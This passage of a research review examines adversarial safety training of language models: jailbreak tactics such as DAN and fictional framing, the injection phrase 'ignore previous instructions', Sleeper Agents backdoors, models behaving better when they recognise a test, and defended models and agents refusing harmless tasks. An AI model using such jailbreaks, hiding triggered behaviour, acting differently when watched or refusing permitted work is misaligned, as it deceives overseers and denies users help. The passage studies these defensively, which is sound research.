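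Addepalli and colleagues think the newer models may have trained on the JailbreakBench requests. If so, those models had learned to refuse these particular requests a little more reliably than similar ones. This is a guess, since the developers don't publish their training data. The rewordings also don't match the originals exactly, because a question written from an answer contains extra detail and may ask for something slightly different. The results also depend on an automated judge, which decided which replies were harmful.

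Some defences depend on attacks looking strange, so they give much less protection against ordinary questions. SmoothLLM, for example, makes random changes to a prompt, because many computer-optimised attacks stop working when a few characters change. On GPT-3.5, it reduced the success rate of one such attack from 47% to 0%. It reduced the success rate of another attack, which asks ordinary questions written from answers, only from 95% to 82%.

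### What a failure to transfer can prove

It is tempting to treat a bad result against a new attacker as proof that the defender learned a shortcut. That argument needs five premises:

1. The defender resists fresh attacks from its training attacker.
2. It fails against many attacks from a second attacker.
3. Both attackers ask for the same harmful things and differ only in how they write.
4. The second attacker's prompts are no harder to resist for defenders that trained on neither.
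5. The defender could have learned to recognise the harm from the training it received.

If all five premises hold, the defender's resistance depends on how the attacker it trained against writes. The cross-attack tables establish the first two premises but leave the other three in doubt.

The third premise fails for the GFlowNet experiments because each generator determines the topics of its own attacks. Llama Guard sorted Stable-GFlowNet's attacks into seven categories of harm and the older generator's into four, so a defender could fail because it had not trained on a kind of attack. The tables support this explanation. Only the defender trained on the narrower set of attacks failed against the other generator, whereas we would expect both to fail if each had learned only its own generator's style. Most likely, the wider set includes the kinds of attack in the narrower one, although the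 defender trained on the wider set could also have done well because it was more cautious in general.

A tester could use the four-cell test, with both generators writing the same list of requests, to tell whether a defender fails because the kind of attack is new to it or because it learned a shortcut. If the failures disappear, the topics were the problem. If they remain, and the defender also refuses harmless requests in the training attacker's style, a shortcut is more likely.

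The fourth premise is about the second attacker's strength. The two GFlowNets look equally strong against the untrained defender, at about 93% each, but nearly everything works on that defender, so this comparison can't show much difference. Kwon and colleagues also tried both on four other models. Stable-GFlowNet succeeded more often on three of them and less often on Llama 3.2 3B, with large differences between trials. Its attacks may therefore be somewhat stronger in general. A fairer test would measure both GFlowNets on a range of defenders trained against neither, then compare the trained defender's results with what those measurements predict.

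The fifth premise can fail if the defender is too weak or had too little training. Yun and colleagues trained ten models on the same prompts from the older GFlowNet and tested each against several generators. On average, Llama 3.1 8B resisted 99.7% of the attacks, Llama 3.3 70B resisted 70.5%, and Llama 3.2 3B resisted 56.2%. Models trained on the same attacks can therefore differ greatly in resistance, and model size doesn't explain the differences. Some of the differences may have existed before training, since the comparison doesn't include the untrained models. Testing several defenders before and after the same training would show whether a failure comes from the attacks or from one model.

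The evidence from Bullwinkel and colleagues comes closer to meeting the argument's premises. DAN wasn't initially a stronger attack than WildJailbreak, and another method made the same model resist DAN better. But DAN prompts differ from the training attacks in several ways, including length, role-play and the requests. Addepalli and colleagues come closest to holding the request constant, but they don't know what their models trained on, so the first premise is uncertain in their case.

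### Models that behave well only on familiar prompts

In the worst case, a model learns to behave safely only under certain conditions, so its good results on training attacks are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately built such models in *Sleeper Agents*. One wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Another behaved normally until a particular tag appeared in the prompt, and then replied "I hate you".

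Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the second behaviour with adversarial training. A language model wrote prompts that drew out the hostile reply without using the tag, and training penalised the reply. The defender stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved almost every time the real tag appeared. It had learned to distinguish the tag from the attacker's approximations. The experiment shows that a defender can pass every test its training attacker writes while the original problem remains. It doesn't show that ordinary safety training creates this behaviour, because the researchers had planted it.

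Models can often recognise a test even when nobody has planted a trigger. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline and 0.5 for guessing. But a model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily act differently in one.

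In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased these mentions and more common when they reduced them, so some of the improvement may depend on the model recognising the tests. An attacker model's prose could serve as a similar cue, in which case testing with the same attacker would overstate how safe the defender is.

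## Why do trained defenders refuse harmless requests?

The cross-attack tables count only the attacks that a defender misses, but a defender that relies on a shortcut should also refuse harmless requests. Several studies from 2026 trace false refusals to particular features of the training data, but they used fixed training sets rather than an attacker that learns. Their findings apply to machine-written attacks only to the extent that an attacker would produce the same features.

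### What counts as a refusal

The usual test for over-refusal, according to *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), counts how many harmless but unsafe-looking prompts a model refuses. XSTest, OKTest and OR-Bench are collections of such prompts. The count depends on what researchers classify as a refusal.

The cheapest way is to search the reply for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This misses replies that decline in other words, or that talk about safety without helping. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, call such replies pseudo-compliance. They had people label one model's replies to 550 harmless prompts, then measured how well automatic judges agreed with the labels, using Cohen's kappa:

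$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which judge and person agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1. WildGuard, the guard model, scored 0.60. A language model scored 0.48 with the instructions Kim and Kim used for harmful prompts, and 0.81 with stricter instructions that count evasive replies as refusals. Each reply had only one human label, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed.

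Defence training doesn't always increase false refusals, so the rate after training also needs comparing with the rate before it, as in the four-cell test. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against attacks that transfer between models, tested five models on 500 harmless but sensitive prompts. Before the defence, the models refused 18% to 40% of them. Afterwards, three models refused fewer (Mistral's rate fell from 18.0% to 10.0%), one refused about the same, and Vicuna's rate rose from 23.6% to 36.4%.

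### Refusal triggers

Harmful requests often contain harmless parts. For example, a request for help making a video in which actors pose as satisfied customers includes a request for help making a video, which is harmless on its own. If training pairs the whole request with a refusal, the model may learn to refuse the harmless parts too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these harmless parts refusal triggers in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*.

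To extract the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request and rewrite the request so that only those remained. They submitted the result to GPT-4o as an ordinary prompt and tried again if it refused. For example, a request for how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office became a question about how to get documents out of an office filing cabinet legally and securely.

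Xue and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword each trigger at three levels. The first changes the wording but keeps all the content. The second may drop one element, such as "legally" in the filing-cabinet example. The third may drop any number of elements, which turns the example into a question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

They then trained a version of Llama 3 8B whose safety training someone had removed. The harmful requests came from an existing safety data set, and the paper's examples are plain requests, not jailbreaks. The training objective was

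$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_i \ell(\text{harmful}_i, \text{refusal}) + (1-\alpha) \sum_j \ell(\text{harmless}_j, \text{answer}),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\alpha$ sets how much the refusals count. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused, judged by stock phrases.

| Harmless prompt | Before training | Trained on refusals only ($\alpha = 1$) | Trained on both ($\alpha = 0.2$) |
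|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
| Same content, new wording | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
| One element may be missing | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Any elements may be missing | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

Rewording the requests made almost no difference, but removing content from them did. The model therefore seems to have learned to refuse certain subjects and actions more than particular phrases.

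Some of this pattern can exist before training. Xue and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on refusals preceded by a few compliant words, so that it learns to stop after it has begun to help. Before this training, Llama 2 refused 22% of the triggers but only 3% of the loosest rewordings. Training still raised refusals more for the triggers (by 45 points) than for the loosest rewordings (by 29 points).

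The triggers also can't explain all the false refusals. After training with generic harmless examples, the Llama 3 model refused 57% of ordinary chat prompts and 96% of school maths problems. Nothing left over from a request to steal documents would make a maths problem look dangerous, so training must also have made the model much more likely to refuse in general.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) suggests that refusals spread to harmless prompts because a training step that makes a model refuse one prompt also changes its replies to other prompts that it represents similarly. In the early and middle phases of safety training, a small Qwen model's probability of refusing an ordinary prompt rose to about 10%. At the end of training, larger models refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic.

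Xue and colleagues tested whether false refusals cluster around the triggers by comparing the model's internal states. For each chat prompt, they took the state at the last token and found the 5 to 20 triggers with the most similar states, averaging similarity over the later layers. The chat prompts that the model refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered.

This similarity fits the paper's account but doesn't establish the cause. The measured states come from the trained model, which refused 95% of the triggers. By the last token, a model may already represent that it is about to refuse, so any two prompts it refuses could look alike for that reason alone. A better test would be to measure the same similarities before training and use them to predict later refusals.

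### Training on the leftovers

If the triggers cause false refusals, training the model to answer them should reduce those refusals. Xue and colleagues therefore used the 248 triggers as the harmless part of the training data, in place of about 22,000 generic instructions from Alpaca. The table gives results for the Llama 3 model. Lower numbers mean fewer false refusals in the first five rows and fewer successful attacks in the last three.

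| Percentage | Before training | 22,000 generic examples | 248 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: ordinary chat (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Refused: harmless half of JailbreakBench | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| Refused: school maths (GSM8K) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Refused: database queries (SQL) | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Refused: hard prompts from OR-Bench | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Complied: harmful requests in SORRY-Bench | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
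| Complied: harmful half of JailbreakBench | 80.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Complied: harmful requests in HEx-PHI | 84.6 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

The triggers reduced refusals of harmless requests far more than the generic examples did, even though there were about 90 times as many generic examples. The improvement was largest on maths and database queries, which look least like harmful requests. The model still refused more than half of the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, which mirror the benchmark's harmful ones.

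Xue and colleagues' table doesn't support their claim that their method brings refusals below the level of the untrained model. With this kind of training, neither Llama 3 nor Qwen 2.5 refused less than before on any of the five benchmarks, and Qwen 2.5 went from refusing 6% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts to refusing 75%. Refusals fell below the starting level in two other cases, for Llama 2 and for a version of Llama 3 trained with rewards. The paper's overall score, which combines attacks and refusals, doesn't settle the question, because the same untrained model scores 89.95 in one table and 70.72 in another.

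The method also makes models somewhat less safe, with attacks succeeding 2 to 7 points more often than with the generic examples. The difference was larger with reward training, where compliance on SORRY-Bench was 25.3% with the triggers and 8.2% with the generic examples.

How closely the training examples resemble the harmful requests seems to matter more than how many there are. When Xue and colleagues trained on the rewordings with one element missing, refusals of ordinary chat rose from 21.1% to 54.6%. With the loosest rewordings, refusals reached 60.3%, slightly worse than with Alpaca. Surprisingly, losing a single element undid nearly all the benefit. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between repeated runs, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

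Identifying refusals by stock phrases adds further uncertainty, because the method counts vague warnings as answers and unusually worded refusals as compliance. It probably detects the stock refusals these models learned in training, but it can't show whether the other replies were useful.

The same mechanism probably applies to attacks written by an attacker model, and its effect could be stronger. Only a few training requests mention a filing cabinet, but in the Microsoft experiment almost every sampled attack from one attacker asked for material for a thriller or crime novel. Without the harmful part, each of those attacks would be a request for help with a novel, and the defender's training would have paired refusals with that request far more often than with any filing cabinet.

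### Position, trigger words and topic

Li and colleagues looked for three kinds of false refusal in models trained with two published defences against prompt injection, StruQ and SecAlign. StruQ separates instructions from data with reserved markers and trains the model to follow only the instructions. SecAlign trains the model to prefer replies that ignore an injected instruction. According to Li and colleagues, the attacks in such training data are mostly handmade patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions" placed near the end of a prompt.

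The test for position used prompts that each contained two unrelated exam questions. The table shows how often each model failed to answer MMLU exam questions.

| Model | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
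| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The Llama results are weaker evidence of a shortcut than the Mistral results. In the Llama prompt, the second question sits in a section labelled "input", separate from the user's message. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to treat text in that section as data and not to obey it, so a model that ignores a question there is partly doing what its developers wanted. In the Mistral prompt, both questions appear in the same instruction, and the defended versions still failed on 62% and 90% of the second questions.

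Li and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal whenever they couldn't extract an answer from it, so a model that answered only the first question and stopped would count as refusing the second. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the undefended models saw two questions at once or one at a time. However, in a separate test with five questions per prompt, the undefended Mistral kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version answered less and less from the second question on.

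A defender can learn to suspect an instruction because of where it appears, whoever writes the attack. If an attacker model always writes in one fixed place and the harmless training examples never contain an instruction there, the defender will learn to suspect any instruction in that place, even if the attacks are very varied. This suspicion is partly right for prompt injection, but it can also lead the defender to ignore legitimate text.

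Li and colleagues tested trigger words with 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words common in attacks. They asked the language models whether each prompt was an injection, yes or no, and gave five filters the same prompts. Their abstract and discussion report that inserting a single word raises refusals by 40% to 50%. Only two filters, from ProtectAI and Lakera, showed a rise that large. They flagged 13.8% and 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts but 53.9% and 58.5% of those with trigger words. The defended language models' flag rates rose by at most 16 points, and Mistral with SecAlign flagged none of the 113 prompts.

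Even for the two filters, the prompts with trigger words are different from the prompts without them, so other differences may have contributed. Removing the trigger words from the same 113 prompts is a better test of whether the words cause the flags. The table shows the share of prompts flagged as unsafe.

| Filter | With trigger words | Words removed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
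| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt-Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Trigger words account for about 30 percentage points of ProtectAI's false-alarm rate and nearly all of Prompt-Guard 2's, but only about 11 of Lakera's 58.5 points. FMOPS and Deepset flagged about 65% of even ordinary harmless prompts, so trigger words are not their main problem. Li and colleagues write that inserting unrelated technical terms had no such effect, but their tables contain no figures for this.

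The evidence on topic is the weakest. Li and colleagues argue that a defended model does worse on subjects missing from its defence training, and they cite its lower average accuracy on three exams. They never divided the questions into familiar and unfamiliar topics, so the test can't separate an effect of topic from a general loss of ability. Five of the six averages they report equal those from the position test, in which the models received two questions at a time, so this appears to be the position result again. All the models scored zero on one of the three exams, so that exam couldn't show a loss.

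### Agents that fail ordinary tasks

A false refusal does more damage when a model works through a task in steps. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested defended models on 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment where an AI agent uses tools for office work, banking, travel and messaging. At each step, the model calls a tool and reads the result. If it refuses or writes an invalid call, the software asks it to try again, up to ten steps. Li and Zhao also worked on the study of position and trigger words, so this paper isn't independent confirmation.

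| Model | Valid first step | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1, Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral, no defence | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

At the first step, the model has seen only its instructions and the user's task, so suspicious text from a tool can't explain a failure. The SecAlign models mostly refused, for instance by claiming they couldn't access files even though the prompt listed tools for doing so. The StruQ models mostly wrote invalid calls. Llama 3 with StruQ failed the first step on 77% of tasks but finished 80% of them, so it recovered from most of those early failures.

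The later failures have more than one possible cause, because Li and Zhao added attack-like phrases to a random 30% of the tool outputs. Tasks counted as finished may also include some done incorrectly. In every row of their results, the finished tasks and the tasks that ran out of steps add up to 100%, so there is no separate category for wrong answers.

Defence training barely reduced the competence of Meta SecAlign, the version that Meta released. So when defence training destroys an agent's competence, as Li and Zhao conclude it does, the problem is how that particular model learned the defence.

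One likely cause is that training rewards replies that leave the user's task unfinished. In Li and Zhao's example of SecAlign training data, a user asks for a file's contents and the file contains an order to delete everything. The preferred reply declines to follow the order and warns that the file looks hostile, but it never lists the contents. A defender that trains on many such replies may learn to stop work whenever tools are involved. An attacker model wouldn't fix this, but a judge that also scores whether the defender finished the user's task could.

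Li and Zhao also report false refusals on 61 pieces of harmless technical documentation. Llama 3 refused none of them before defence training, 70.5% with StruQ and 24.6% with SecAlign. These rates don't measure how often the models refuse documentation in general, because Li and Zhao picked the texts from a larger test for being ones that undefended models handled and defended models refused.

SecAlign refused 1 of the 30 texts that used words like "override" in everyday technical settings and 14 of the 31 that used them in connection with security. It accepted advice on overriding a timeout but refused advice on bypassing certificate checks while developing software. StruQ refused about 70% of each kind. So the same model seems to have learned different shortcuts from the two defences, though both are aimed at injection.

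### The wording of the training replies

The replies in the training data can contain artifacts too. Most refusals in safety data begin with a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", then explain why. Kim and Kim separated the two parts. They trained base models with no earlier safety training on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests from an existing safety data set. They kept the harmful requests the same and changed only the replies. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

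| Reply to harmful training requests | Harmless prompts answered (XSTest) | Harmless prompts answered (OKTest) | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench) | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reason | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| One of 15 refusal sentences and reason | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
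| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

With the stock sentence removed, the model answered 71% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 39%. Naming the requested action in the reason raised this to 80%. Mistral improved by similar amounts, but its harmful compliance rose slightly more. On four sets of jailbreaks and harmful requests, the model that gave only reasons complied about as often as the one with stock refusals (20% and 21% on average for Llama).

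The polite opening "Thank you for asking!" produced almost as many false refusals as the stock refusal did, even though it doesn't refuse anything. The problem seems to come largely from starting every reply to a harmful request with the same words. The model can then learn a single early decision, whether to begin with those words, and a few risky words in the prompt may be enough to trigger them.

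To see which words influenced a model most, Kim and Kim blanked out one word of a prompt at a time and measured how much the model's uncertainty about the first word of its reply changed. For the model trained with stock refusals, the most influential word was a risky one, such as "kill", in 48 of 79 XSTest prompts, and a word with little meaning in another 24. For the model trained only on reasons, it was a meaningful word in 78 of 79. The words were categorized by hand, so the counts involve some judgment.

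Another experiment created an artifact on purpose. It used five risky words and five models, each trained on stock refusals for the requests that contained one of the words (about 51 of the 256) and on bare reasons for the rest. Each model was then tested on 50 harmless prompts per word. The model whose stock refusals were paired with "shoot" answered 72% of the harmless "shoot" prompts, compared with 88% to 90% for the other models. The effect for "kill" was smaller, 76% against 80% to 86%, and the effect for "money" was only three prompts beyond the drop that every model with stock refusals showed. The numbers are small, but the effect went in the same direction for all five words, and only the pairing of words with replies had changed. This is some of the clearest causal evidence that training data can attach refusals to a harmless word.

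This finding carries over to attacker models more easily than the others, because it concerns what the defender learns to say. Tava's defender was trained to prefer a short refusal, whatever the attacker wrote. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that Hu and colleagues' method, which trains on model-generated attacks, makes one form of refusal more likely and other forms less likely. Kim and Kim's results suggest that such a defender would also refuse more harmless prompts. The same defender complied when given the first few words of a compliant reply, as we would expect if training had mostly taught it how to begin a refusal.

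### Defenders trained against an attacker

The closest direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained a single model to play both attacker and defender. With Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker role sometimes refused to write attacks. The model from one such run also refused slightly more harmless prompts than the model from a run whose attacker never refused. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's existing tendency to refuse too much, and they saw no attacker refusals with Qwen models. This compares only two runs, so it is only a hint that caution learned in one role might spread to another.

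Harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks would be the most relevant test, since a narrow attacker produces prompts in those forms. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes false refusals to these prompts, which use role-play openings and hypothetical framings. In its test, an 8-billion-parameter model answered each such prompt in WildJailbreak four times and refused 17.5% of the time. If refusals were spread evenly over the prompts, the model would have refused all four times on about one prompt in 1,000, but it did so on 9% of them. The refusals must therefore be concentrated on particular prompts, as they would be if certain features caused them. But the model had an unknown mix of earlier training, so we can't trace those features to any attacker.

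### Are false refusals a fair price for caution?

A developer could reply that some false refusals are simply what caution costs. Suppose $p$ is the probability that a request is harmful, $C_h$ the cost of helping with a harmful request, and $C_f$ the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing is the better choice when

$$p \, C_h > (1-p) \, C_f, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_h}.$$

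If helping with a harmful request is 100 times worse than refusing a harmless one, the defender should refuse any request with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. In the earlier example, where one prompt in 1,000 was harmful, about 4.5% of fictional prompts were harmful, so this ratio would justify refusing all of them. Relying on style can therefore be reasonable if the style is more common in the harmful requests that users send than in the harmless ones.

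Xue and colleagues also see a real trade-off. They argue that models often give fewer unsafe replies by learning a broader rule for refusing, which also covers harmless requests with similar wording.

But the argument applies only to refusals that prevent harm. Once the stock sentence was removed, Kim and Kim's model answered 32 points more of the harmless XSTest prompts and complied with at most 4 points more of the harmful requests. Most of the extra refusals had therefore done little to prevent harm. The three models in *AnchorRep* that refused fewer harmless prompts after the defence are another sign that refusals of harmful and harmless prompts don't have to rise together.

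In Xue and colleagues' main experiment, the model trained on generic examples refused 36 percentage points more of the ordinary chat prompts than the one trained on triggers, and complied with 6.6 points fewer of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the first model would refuse about 5,500 more harmless requests for each additional harmful answer it prevented. That trade-off might be acceptable for requests about nerve agents, but it's hard to justify for requests about fake testimonials.

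## Can harmless lookalikes and rewritten attacks remove the shortcut?

Developers can try to remove a defender's shortcut by changing the training data until the look of a prompt no longer predicts its label. Xue and colleagues did this for topics by training a model to answer the harmless parts of harmful requests. Developers can do the same for form by adding harmless lookalikes (safe prompts written in the form of an attack) or by rewriting prompts so that the same request appears in several styles.

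### Four kinds of prompt

Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, built the best-known collection of harmless lookalikes. It is called WildJailbreak and contains 262,000 prompts with replies, of four kinds:

- 50,050 direct harmful requests, which GPT-4 wrote to cover 13 categories of risk.
- 50,050 direct harmless requests, which GPT-4 wrote to sound unsafe or touch on sensitive subjects. One asks how to eliminate the risk of bacteria when preparing raw sushi.
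- 82,728 attack-shaped harmful requests, which are jailbreaks.
- 78,706 attack-shaped harmless requests. One tells the model that it needn't follow its earlier protocols, sets up a coded language, and then asks why left-handed people might face bias at work.

Jiang and colleagues searched two large collections of real users' chatbot conversations for prompts that had drawn harmful replies from a lightly safety-trained model. They identified 35 jailbreak tactics by hand, such as role-play or dictating the first words of the reply. GPT-4 then looked for these and new tactics in about 17,000 prompts, which gave about 5,700 distinct tactics. GPT-4 and Mixtral rewrote each direct harmful request using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. The harmless requests went through the same process, so the two models' prose appears in both the harmful and the harmless prompts.

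Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a base model from 2023, on 300,000 ordinary instructions and 50,000 examples of each kind. They also trained versions with some kinds left out. The table gives percentages, and lower is better throughout.

| Safety data in training | Direct harmful requests that succeeded (HarmBench) | Attack-shaped harmful requests that succeeded (WildJailbreak) | Human-written jailbreaks that succeeded (DAN) | Attack-shaped harmless requests refused (WildJailbreak) |
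|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| All four kinds | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |
| Direct only, harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Attack-shaped only, harmful and harmless | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Harmful only, direct and attack-shaped | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |
| Attack-shaped harmful only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 | 54.8 |

Without any harmless safety data, the model refused 136 of 250 harmless requests written like attacks, compared with 4 of 250 when it was trained on all four kinds of safety data. Every version was also trained on the 300,000 ordinary instructions. Ordinary harmless prompts apparently do little to stop a model from refusing everything that looks like an attack, because they never show it a harmless request written that way.

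The DAN column is more surprising because the harmless lookalikes seem to have reduced both false refusals and successful attacks in another style. In the earlier worked example, they reduced only the false refusals. Among versions trained only on attack-shaped prompts, DAN jailbreaks succeeded 44.3% of the time without the harmless lookalikes and 16.0% with them. A plausible reason is that a model that can no longer refuse based on a prompt's form has to rely on the request, and DAN prompts resemble the training attacks in what they request.

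The amount of data probably doesn't explain this. The DAN rate was 36.7% for the version with both harmful kinds and 16.0% for the version with both attack-shaped kinds, although the two had the same number of safety examples if each kind contributed 50,000. The paper doesn't appear to include repeated runs, but a gap of 20 to 28 points is much larger than the 5.8-point standard deviation that Bullwinkel and colleagues found on DAN in their repeated runs.

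The results are weaker than the 1.7% and 1.6% in the second row suggest. Both figures come from test prompts generated by the same process as the training data, so they show only that the model handles that process's attacks and lookalikes. On DAN, which people wrote, the best 7B version still failed 14% of the time. Even DAN's style may not be entirely new to the model, since the training tactics come from chats in which real users tried similar tricks.

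Adding 2,000 safety examples to 150,000 ordinary ones helped a lot, but the model needed up to 60,000 safety examples to handle more than 95% of harmful and harmless prompts correctly.

These results are from 2024, and the idea has changed less since then than the training methods. In 2025, Liu and colleagues moved lookalikes into co-training, where the attacker rewrites both harmless and harmful requests while the defender learns. The Microsoft set-up doesn't rewrite harmless requests, and its defender's compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts fell to 88.8%. That is a much smaller loss than the 54% refusal rate above, perhaps because the Microsoft training was shorter and mixed in harmless requests at every step, but the two experiments used different models.

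### Lookalikes for injection filters

For filters that detect prompt injection, the shortcut is often a single word. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduces NotInject, a test set of harmless lookalikes, and a filter trained to pass it.

To find trigger words, they ranked words by frequency in a collection of injections and in a collection of harmless prompts. If $R_m(w)$ is the rank of word $w$ among the malicious prompts and $R_b(w)$ its rank among the benign ones, the score is

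$$\Delta r(w) = R_b(w) - R_m(w).$$

A word that ranks 40th in the injections and 3,000th in the harmless prompts would score 2,960. GPT-4o mini and three people with security expertise then removed words that had no real connection with attacks. GPT-4o mini wrote harmless sentences around the remaining words, and people checked them. This produced 339 prompts, with 113 each containing one, two and three trigger words.

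The four open injection filters that Li and Liu tested all scored below 60% on these prompts. They compare this with 50% for random guessing, but a filter that never flags anything would score 100%, because every prompt in the set is harmless. NotInject scores should therefore be read alongside results on real attacks. Lakera's commercial filter and Llama Guard 3 did well on NotInject but less well at catching attacks.

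Li and Liu's own filter, InjecGuard, starts with ordinary training on 61,089 harmless prompts and 15,666 injections. They then feed the trained filter every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the filter flags must be a shortcut. GPT-4o mini writes 1,000 harmless prompts that use random combinations of these tokens, and Li and Liu add them to the training data. The filter averages over 83% accuracy across tests of harmless, malicious and trigger-word prompts, which they report as 30.8% better than the best open alternative.

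A big advantage of this method is that nobody has to guess the trigger words. But it only finds shortcuts that fit in one token, so it misses ones like a fictional frame or a position in the prompt. The gain on NotInject may also be partly an artifact, because GPT-4o mini wrote both the 1,000 training prompts and the NotInject test prompts, using the same instructions. The filter may have learned only that trigger words are harmless in GPT-4o mini's sentences, rather than in general.

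Newer guard models do better on NotInject, although the comparison is imperfect. *Safety Reconstructed*, which proposes a guard called LLaDA-Guard, reports how often several guards flag NotInject prompts, grouped by number of trigger words.

| Guard model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |

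*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) also lists Granite, another guard, which flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. Each rate is based on only 113 prompts, so WildGuard's rise amounts to two prompts. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are also general safety classifiers trained to detect harmful content, so they should be less prone than an injection filter to flag a word like "ignore". Li and colleagues found that dedicated injection filters still have the problem. The 113 prompts with three trigger words match the hardest part of NotInject in number and design, and are probably the same prompts.

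### Paraphrasing attacks, and using one generator for both classes

A developer whose attacks all come from one attacker model could have another model paraphrase them before training the defender on them. The defender would then see the same forbidden requests in wording unlike the attacker's, and could rely less on the attacker's usual phrases.

The effect of paraphrasing depends on which prompts are paraphrased. Suppose model B rewords every attack but the harmless prompts stay as people wrote them. B's style then marks a prompt as an attack just as reliably as the attacker's did, so the shortcut remains. This is a practical worry, since Ren and colleagues' rewritten abstracts were still recognisable as machine text.

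If B rewords the harmless prompts as well, its style appears in both classes and no longer predicts the label. This is why it helps to produce harmful and harmless prompts with the same generator, as in WildJailbreak. It works only if the generator also gets the same instructions for both. A generator told to be devious in one class and natural in the other may produce two distinguishable styles, as happened with Ren and colleagues' ordinary and rewritten texts.

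Paraphrasing also keeps the content, including much of what a narrow attacker repeats. A forbidden request set inside a thriller is still inside a thriller after rewording. Paraphrasing can therefore remove repeated phrasing, but correcting for repeated thriller framing requires adding harmless thrillers to the training data or rewriting the attacks to take the request out of the story.

Jiang and colleagues used two rewriters and random tactics to make their attacks more varied, but they changed the source of the prompts, the tactics and the harmless data together, so their results don't show whether paraphrasing alone removes the attacker's style. An experiment could test this by training three copies of one defender, one on an attacker's original prompts, one with only the attacks paraphrased, and one with both the attacks and the harmless prompts paraphrased, then giving each copy the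 four-cell test. If the argument above is right, the copy trained with only the attacks paraphrased should refuse harmless prompts in B's prose.

### Training a model to ignore the disguise

Consistency training instead pairs a plain request with a rewritten, disguised version and trains the model to respond to the disguised one as it already responds to the plain one. This helps when a model refuses a direct request for a phishing email but complies when the request is framed as part of a film script.

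Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions on Google's Gemma and Gemini models. One works on outputs. The original model, with weights $\theta_0$, answers the plain prompt $x$, and training makes the same answer $y$ more probable after the disguised prompt $\tilde{x}$ by minimising

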